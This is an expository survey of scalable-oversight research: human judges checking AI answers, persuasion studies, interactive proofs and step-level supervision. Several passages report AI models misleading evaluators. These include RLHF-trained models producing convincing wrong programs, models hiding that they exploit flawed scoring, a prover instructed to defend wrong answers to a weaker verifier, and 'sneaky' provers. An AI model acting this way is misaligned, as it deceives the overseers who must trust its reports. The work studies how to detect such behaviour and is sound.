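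With ordinary training, the rate of false agreement was 47.9%, about the same as before training. With the labels, it fell to 21.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information in the labels, not from the extra text.

The runs behind this average differed widely. The researchers trained the model nine times, changing only the random seed. Six runs learned to follow the label, and three failed, remaining about as agreeable as the original model. If those three stayed near the original rate, the other six must have averaged around 10%. With sums, anyone can see which runs failed and discard them. On a task that people can't check, a developer who trained one model this way would have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a failed run and no direct way to find out.

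In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

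The evaluators in both experiments had a single known fault, which the researchers could describe exactly in every prompt. People who supervise a more capable system may know that they are easily flattered or politically biased, and could say so. But they can't accurately describe a mistake they don't know they are making, such as an engineer never thinking to test her programs with the date 29 February.

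## How well people judge answers they could not produce

A model that learns from human evaluators may learn their mistakes, so it matters how many mistakes people make. Researchers measure this by giving human judges an AI assistant and questions with known answers. A judge's *accuracy* is the share of questions she gets right, and her *confidence* is the probability she assigns to being right. Her *agreement* with the AI is how often her final answer matches its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. To *defer* is to accept every answer the AI gives, so her *gain over deferring* is her accuracy minus the AI's.

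Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A judge who would get 60 right on her own reads its answers and rejects 10 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. She gets 70 + 5 = 75 right, which is 15 more than she would have got alone but 5 fewer than if she had accepted every answer. Neither her 85% agreement with the assistant nor her confidence would reveal that her rejections lowered her score.

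More generally, suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, and the judge rejects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its correct ones. Her gain over deferring is

$$(1-a)c - af,$$

which is positive only if $c/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, she has to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects correct ones. With one that is right 99% of the time, she has to do so at more than 99 times the rate. Deferring therefore becomes harder to beat as AI systems improve.

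Deferring is no use as oversight, though, because it lets every mistake through. The judge in the example caught five errors but also rejected ten correct answers. That does less harm than deferring if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

### Sandwiching

To test people on questions those people can't answer, experimenters need others who know the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the AI knows less than a group of experts but more than a second, less expert group. The less expert group tries to get reliable answers from the AI without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then check the results. If the group's method failed, the experimenters change it and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, which people could then use on questions no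 expert can answer.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in 2022, using the exam questions and the timed questions about short stories described earlier. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, which had 52 billion parameters.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
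| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People who used the model scored about ten percentage points higher on both tasks than they would have by simply accepting its answers. Their average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the story questions. Some of this confidence was misplaced. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' votes, 81% of the exam answers and 88% of the story answers with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were correct.

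The researchers told participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers wouldn't have that feedback, but the feedback seems to have made little difference, since participants' accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The researchers also excluded the best unaided participant from each task because those two people did better alone than the model did. Excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

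### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

People using a model can score higher than either they or the model would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions. If she guessed the rest, she would get about 55 right. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and uses the model's answers for the other 60, she will get 40 + 39 = 79 right. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the exam results in the table.

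In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and suggested that something like this explained part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. People may have talked for longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the conversations did harm. But one would not expect it if questioning the model had produced most of the gain.

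This strategy stops working once the model has all the information the person has, because the person then has nothing to add. It also can't explain the results on the reading questions, where participants hadn't had time to read the story and Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. On those questions, participants reported asking the model for quotations that supported its answer and then searching the story for them. I think the reading results are better evidence for oversight than the exam results, because the model gave people something they could check.

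### More research and more confidence in wrong answers

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that few participants could answer from memory, and picked each person's four so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three right. Participants answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They averaged 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, which was still below the model's 75%.

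Participants did catch some of the model's errors. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so participants only had to accept it. In another 40, Recchia and colleagues found that participants had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both. But these successes didn't make up for the correct answers that participants rejected.

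For the main experiment, the researchers tried to make oversight easier. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Participants read GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 itself.

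In both groups, people's average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. How much that should count depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose someone thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and her research would expose a wrong answer only 20% of the time and never seem to refute a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise only to

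$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.79.$$

If her research would expose 90% of wrong answers, finding nothing should raise her confidence to 97%. So it can be reasonable to become more confident in a particular answer that is wrong. But if people weigh the evidence correctly, their *average* confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the 20% example, confidence would rise to 79% for four out of five wrong answers and drop to zero for the fifth, for an average of 63%. The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that participants treated a failed search as stronger evidence than it was. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe.

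GPT-4's lists may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the others used up research time.

These results leave open whether people can oversee AI systems. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help, on two-choice questions in specialised fields, with judges who had little background in them. Experts might do better, and so might people who hear a longer debate between AI systems. The main experiment was also designed to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, at the time of writing, the researchers knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges do better than they did by reading a leading model's own answer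 and argument.

Other research suggests that the result of pairing people with AI depends on which of them is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with. The overall loss did not appear when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 were considered.

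### Convincing wrong explanations

An assistant's explanations may make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to mislead. One group saw only the claims, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and another saw ChatGPT's explanation of why each claim was true or false. ChatGPT had the same passages and was right 78% of the time.

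People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, and those who read the explanations were right 74% of the time. Readers would again have done better by always deferring to the assistant, which was right 78% of the time. When the explanation was right, readers were right 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, while people with no help got 49% of the same claims right. Readers therefore rejected 35% of the wrong explanations and 13% of the correct ones, which made them about 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong explanation as a correct one. To beat the assistant, they needed to be more than 3.5 times as likely.

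People who read the Wikipedia passages instead of the explanations were right 73% of the time overall and 54% of the time on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. But they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the explanations. People given both did no better than people given only the passages.

Another group read two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. When the single explanation was wrong, this group was 56% accurate, compared with 35% for people who read only that explanation. When it was right, the group was 73% accurate, compared with 87%. Because ChatGPT was usually right, Si and colleagues' figures imply that the improvement on the first kind of claim added less than 5 percentage points to overall accuracy, while the decline on the second subtracted about 11.

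Recchia and colleagues later found a similar benefit in their first experiment. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more. Their probability estimates were also less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group, and both studies used versions of GPT-3.5, so neither shows how large the effect would be with current models.

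### Training on approval

ChatGPT's wrong explanations persuaded people even though nobody had asked it to mislead them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on human ratings or on a model's predictions of them, could make this worse by rewarding whatever convinces evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems.

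The researchers gave people three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, depending on the task and the training signal, although the outputs were barely more accurate. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one of the reading experiments and from 30% to 48% in programming. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

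However, these figures may not reflect ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, which they consider clear in theory and already seen in practice, but they object to using this experiment to measure it.

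*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after feedback training, more than 80% of a model's responses earned an evaluator's top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. So higher ratings can come with less honest answers, even when the model doesn't get more answers wrong.

### Critiques, fact-checkers and code review

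An assistant may be more useful if it points to a specific flaw instead of giving a verdict, because flaws, like the bugs in Leike's example, are often easier to confirm than to find. William Saunders and colleagues studied model-written critiques of this kind in 2022, and Bowman and colleagues cite the results as earlier evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks. In 2024 OpenAI developed a critic that helps people catch bugs in code written by language models. Wen and colleagues note that the 2022 study, unlike most research on AI assistance, tested its method on subtle, misleading errors. This matters because a method that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help them find convincing ones.

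Google DeepMind has built an assistant that helps people rate the factual accuracy of AI responses by searching for evidence and writing a report. The raters are worse at checking facts than the assistant, which is worse than expert fact-checkers, so this is roughly a sandwiching experiment. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, one of the researchers explains that an improvement in average accuracy can hide two problems. Raters trust the assistant too much if they do worse than they would alone when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right. The ChatGPT explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment produced both problems. The DeepMind team was considering remedies such as showing raters only the evidence, without a verdict, or varying the help according to how confident the model is. The talk gave no results.

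In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model at OpenAI reviewed every change staff proposed to internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. She argued that a comment is worth making only if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the effort of checking it and the possible harm from its being wrong. Suppose a bug would waste ten hours, a comment takes one hour to check, and a false alarm wastes one further hour. If the comment is right with probability $p$, its expected benefit is $10p - 1 - (1-p)$ hours, which is positive when $p$ is above about 18%. A reviewer that lists every possible problem will find more bugs, but more of its comments will fall below that threshold.

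Positive reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but not that the comments are correct. A developer may approve a mistaken comment, and nobody reacts to a bug that the reviewer missed. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. She also said that people were starting to treat the model's approval as a sign that code was safe to use. The model that reviewed the code had also written much of it, so there was a risk that it would write code in ways its own review would not catch.

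OpenAI also tracked how often developers changed their code in response to a comment and how many problems remained afterwards. These are better signs of success than approval, but the company can count only the problems that somebody eventually finds.

### What being convinced is worth

In all these experiments, people accepted wrong answers that seemed convincing. This matters more as AI systems become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans changed people's views on British policy questions in 18,978 text conversations. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

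The AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still shifted agreement by 4.1 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

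Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

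Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. But an overseer often has to approve or reject an answer soon after reading the argument for it, when the effect is strongest.

The participants were online volunteers discussing political opinions, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. Overseers who know that an AI may be wrong might be harder to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with its own goals could try to persuade the people who audit it.

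A more persuasive AI can make a judge's conviction weaker evidence that a conclusion is true. Suppose she starts out thinking that the conclusion is as likely to be true as false. If the AI's arguments would convince her 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% of the time when it is false, then being convinced triples the odds that it is true, and she should raise her probability from 50% to 75%. If a more persuasive AI would convince her 95% of the time when the conclusion is true and 85% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise her probability only to about 53%, even though she may feel just as sure. Greater persuasiveness doesn't weaken the evidence if it mainly helps true conclusions. If an AI would convince her of true conclusions 95% of the time and false ones only 5% of the time, being convinced should raise her probability to 95%.

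Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a language model is more persuasive when it argues for true conclusions than for false ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

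Two results are more hopeful. Arguments against the conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for it did, and when Costello and colleagues later corrected the false arguments, the correction reversed the arguments' effect. They could do this because they knew which arguments were false. An overseer who can't check the conclusion would need another source of correction, perhaps an opposing AI or people who each check a single step.

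## Checking an argument piece by piece

When an AI system gives a long argument for its answer, an overseer who can't judge the whole argument may still be able to judge parts of it. She can ask whether the argument is *valid*, meaning that each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. She can also ask whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its answer.

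### Valid arguments and faithful explanations

Suppose a model outputs the argument that 8,051 is not prime because it equals $90^2 - 7^2$, which is $(90-7)(90+7)$. The model may have found this by looking for nearby squares, or it may have retained from training that 83 × 97 is 8,051 and produced the argument about squares afterwards. The argument is valid either way, because whether one step follows from another doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Anyone who confirms that $90^2$ is 8,100 and $7^2$ is 49 therefore has a conclusive reason to accept that 8,051 is not prime.

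An explanation can also be faithful without proving the answer is right. If the model had answered "not prime" because most four-digit numbers aren't prime, reporting that reason would be honest but would leave about a 12% chance that the answer was wrong.

Written reasoning is often a poor guide to what influenced an answer. In the experiment by Biddulph and colleagues, models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring didn't consistently mention doing so in their reasoning. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite earlier studies in which models' reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers. They therefore ask whether people can check an explanation's claims without assuming that it describes the model's calculations.

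Checking an argument piece by piece works best for proofs. If an argument proves its conclusion from true premises, nothing it leaves out could make the conclusion false. But an argument from evidence can mislead by omission. Suppose a model recommends a drug and accurately cites five favourable trials, but leaves out five unfavourable ones because it has guessed which answer the user wants. An overseer who checks every statement will find them all true and still be misled. For medical advice or a forecast, she also needs to know how the model chose its evidence, or to search for missing evidence herself.

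### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true by answering her questions. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, but she can choose her questions at random. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed the idea in the 1980s.

For example, suppose Ana is colour-blind and two balls look identical to her. Ben says they have different colours. Ana holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then has to say whether she swapped them. He will always be right if the colours differ, but if they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers would therefore give Ana strong evidence of a difference she can't see.

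A checking procedure is *complete* if it usually accepts true claims from an honest prover, and *sound* if it rarely accepts false claims, whatever the prover does. Ana's procedure always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one less than 0.1% of the time. A useful procedure needs both properties, since a verifier could achieve perfect completeness alone by accepting everything, or perfect soundness alone by rejecting everything. Checking the certificates that define NP is a simple special case, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it without randomness.

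In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Zhang and his co-authors adapted the theory to a person who questions a language model, may misread what it shows her, and has limited time for questions.

### Spot checks on a conference schedule

The main example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. With ten sessions, the organiser can list 100 requirements. Ten of these are that each session fits the availability of its speakers and room. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, with two requirements per pair, that the sessions don't need the same speaker at the same time and that they don't need the same room at the same time. The organiser writes the list before talking to the AI, so its answers can't affect what she checks.

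The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose the schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If she draws the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, the check will fail whatever the AI says.

If that is the only violated requirement, a random check has a 99% chance of missing it. By the same calculation as for the 300 pumps, she needs 299 independent checks to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%.

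All these checks also give the organiser more chances to make a mistake. Suppose she does each check correctly 99.9% of the time, and that any mistake on a good schedule makes her think she has found a conflict. Since one failed check is enough for rejection, a schedule with no conflicts will survive all 299 checks with probability

$$0.999^{299} \approx 0.74.$$

She would therefore reject about a quarter of good schedules. In practice, she would probably recheck an apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule, which the procedure doesn't allow for.

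With a list this short, she would do better to check every requirement once. That takes 100 checks, catches the conflict 99.9% of the time, and passes a good schedule at least 90% of the time. Random checks are most useful when a false claim violates many requirements. If 5% of the requirements were violated, 59 random checks would bring the chance of missing every violation below 5%, even on a list of a million.

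The organiser may prefer to check entries that look suspicious. This could expose a conflict much sooner, but the AI might steer her towards harmless entries, so the chance that these checks will find a conflict is unknown. Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing them with random checks and counting only the guaranteed value of the random ones. If a fifth of her checks are random and she does 90% of checks correctly, she needs 1,663 passed checks to reach the 5% target. Even if every check is random, she needs 332, and the guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes them all is then almost zero.

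### Why a matrix product is cheaper to check

Some claims need far fewer checks. A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large matrices takes a great deal of arithmetic. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to test a claimed product. Suppose an AI system says that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

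Call the three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of $C$ to get a list $t$ of zeros and ones. She multiplies $B$ by $t$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $t$. If the claim is true, the two sides always match.

With $t = (0,1)$, $Bt$ is $(6,8)$ and $A(Bt)$ is $(22,50)$, but $Ct$ is $(22,51)$, so the claim that $AB = C$ is false. The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $t = (1,0)$, $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ are both $(19,43)$, so the check does not detect the error. Of the four possible values of $t$, only the two with a one in second place reveal it.

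The same argument works for matrices of any size. Suppose the entry of $C$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is wrong. With the other coin tosses held fixed, changing the toss for column $k$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row $j$ by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both times. Each check therefore has at most a 50% chance of missing the error, and the chance that five checks all miss it is at most $1/32$, or about 3%. If the verifier does each check correctly 99.9% of the time, a true claim survives all five at least 99.5% of the time.

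The matrix check takes less work because a single wrong entry anywhere in $C$ has at least a 50% chance of affecting the check's result, whereas checking one of the schedule's requirements gives no information about the other 99. The organiser could also catch a conflict at least half the time by testing a random half of the requirements for violations, but she would have to check every requirement in that half. The matrix check combines the entries algebraically, so nobody has to calculate the correct ones.

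This saving grows with the size of the matrices. For 20-by-20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for computing the whole product the ordinary way. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they take about 30 million instead of 2 billion. The number of checks an overseer needs depends heavily on whether an error in one place affects the result of a check made elsewhere. Someone who wants to make long arguments easier to check could look for ways to write them so that an error in one part affects the results of checks on other parts.

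### Two theorems and what they require

Zhang and colleagues' procedure tracks evidence with a score that starts at 1. Suppose a check, as the verifier actually carries it out, passes a false claim with probability at most $\bar q$. Each pass then multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$. The verifier accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. She rejects the claim if any check fails or she runs out of time.

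For $\delta = 5\%$, the total has to reach 20. If she makes no mistakes, each matrix check doubles the total, so it grows from 1 to 32 in five checks. Each check on the schedule multiplies it by only about 1.01.

The procedure needs three inputs for every check:

- $q$, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly
- $c$, a lower limit on the chance that she does it correctly
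- $a$, a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

The first two give $\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$. The first theorem, on soundness, is that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything she has asked. This doesn't require the AI to be honest. The second theorem, on completeness, is that she accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least

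$$a_1c_1 \times a_2c_2 \times \cdots \times a_Kc_K,$$

provided that $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and she has time for them. Extra checks lower the chance of accepting a false claim, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one. In one of the paper's matrix examples, four checks are too few to meet the first target and six are too many to meet the second, so only five will do.

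The paper also compares those five checks with multiplying the matrices out in full. The full calculation would expose every error if the person made no mistakes, but the example assumes that she does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. That leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false product, which the five easier checks reduce to 3.3%. This advantage depends on how difficult the full calculation is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty, the full calculation met both targets too.

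Nobody has measured the human inputs for either example. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because $c$ has to hold after any conversation, including one where the AI gives accurate but confusing answers. The limits apply only to one review of one fixed claim. If an AI could submit 20 different false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, and the reviews were independent, the chance that at least one was accepted would be about 64%.

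A more basic requirement is a set of checks with a known chance of exposing any false claim. The schedule can be checked against a complete list of requirements and the matrix product can be checked with algebra, but no such checks exist for a plan to respond to a rival's weapons programme over twenty years. The paper also excludes contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even where the method applies, the conversation may not add much. The verifier can test a claimed matrix product without asking the AI anything, and the paper leaves open whether a dialogue is better than a written presentation of the same evidence.

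### Simulations without human judges

The paper's experiments used a second language model as the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and gave supporting claims that could be checked separately. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. The researchers recorded how often the verifier accepted the prover's original answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder.

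| Prover and verifier | Questions | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 37% | 73% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one, so its acceptance was useful evidence. On HLE, it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, though this difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

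In another test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers. It accepted 18 when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep its defence convincing. Both numbers are fairly low, but a model trained against Haiku might get many more wrong answers accepted.

The simulations don't test the theorems, because the verifier chose its own challenges instead of drawing them from a list with a known chance of finding errors, and it used no threshold for acceptance. The simulations also can't show how often people would make mistakes.

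### Labelling each step in mathematics

Developers can use judgements about single steps both to check finished answers and to train AI systems. *Outcome supervision* gives a solution one label, based on whether its final answer is right, whereas *process supervision* labels every step. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Outcome supervision rewards this solution, but process supervision marks the step as wrong.

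In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared training with feedback on each step of a solution to training with feedback on only the final answer. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition-style maths problems. They trained a model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score.

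The researchers then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and chose one solution per problem. Choosing the solution with the highest step-based score solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using a model trained only on final answers and 69.6% using the most common answer. The step-based model also did better than the outcome-based one on recent school science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8%.

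The two models had different training data, so the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step-based model in place of human labellers, and step labels still worked better. However, they used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Such training could have taught that model to write steps that look correct but aren't.

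That weakness is one reason later researchers have looked for alternatives. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model trained to judge steps can be gamed just like one trained to judge answers, and proposes using programs to check steps where possible. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that models trained to judge steps typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets used to train them. On those harder problems, they did worse than language models that were simply told to criticise each step.

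Human labels are also expensive, especially when the labellers have to be experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which a program takes a solution up to a certain step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. If eight of ten attempts succeed, the step gets a score of 0.8. This costs less than human labelling, but someone has to know the right answer already, so it can't supply labels for questions that nobody can answer. A wrong step can also get a high score if the model tends to correct it later.

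*LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof assistant Lean to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Step supervision is still in use, but fewer of the labels come from people. Human labels are useful to an overseer because each one records something a person could check.

### Judges who see only one step

Even if people can judge each step of an argument, the whole may be too long for anyone to read. In *factored evaluation*, each judge sees only one step, and a fixed rule combines the judges' verdicts. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert.

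An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who never saw the full review estimated how likely each step's claim was to be true, using only the evidence for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

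Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims. Judges who saw only the main claim couldn't tell true from false. With both levels of support, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

These figures also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing which settings worked best. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on the rule. With another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The researchers called the method brittle in its current form.

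The mistakes show that short quotations can miss evidence spread across a text. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Several remarks elsewhere in the review suggested that they were older, including one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation made this clear. A judge who saw only the quotations had little reason to doubt a claim that a reader of the whole review would have recognized as false.

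Judges also missed gaps between steps. In one argument, the smaller claims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements were spreading, but the review actually praised the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so they could not point out the gap.

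Smaller steps would be easier to judge, but because every step must pass, adding more steps would make true claims harder to accept. If a panel wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, a valid argument of four steps passes about 96% of the time, while one of 100 steps passes about 37% of the time. Smaller steps also may not expose a false claim, because someone might be able to build an *obfuscated argument* for it, in which every step looks plausible and nobody can find the faulty one.

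### Training a model to be easy to check

In all these methods, someone has to divide an argument into pieces that people can judge. Another approach is to train the AI system to write arguments that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They use *legibility* to mean how easily someone can tell whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

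Models might need to be trained to write solutions that people can follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that when a model was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

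The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It repeats these steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples the prover has written.
2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
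3. The new sneaky solutions join the verifier's training examples, so the same tricks work less well in the next round.

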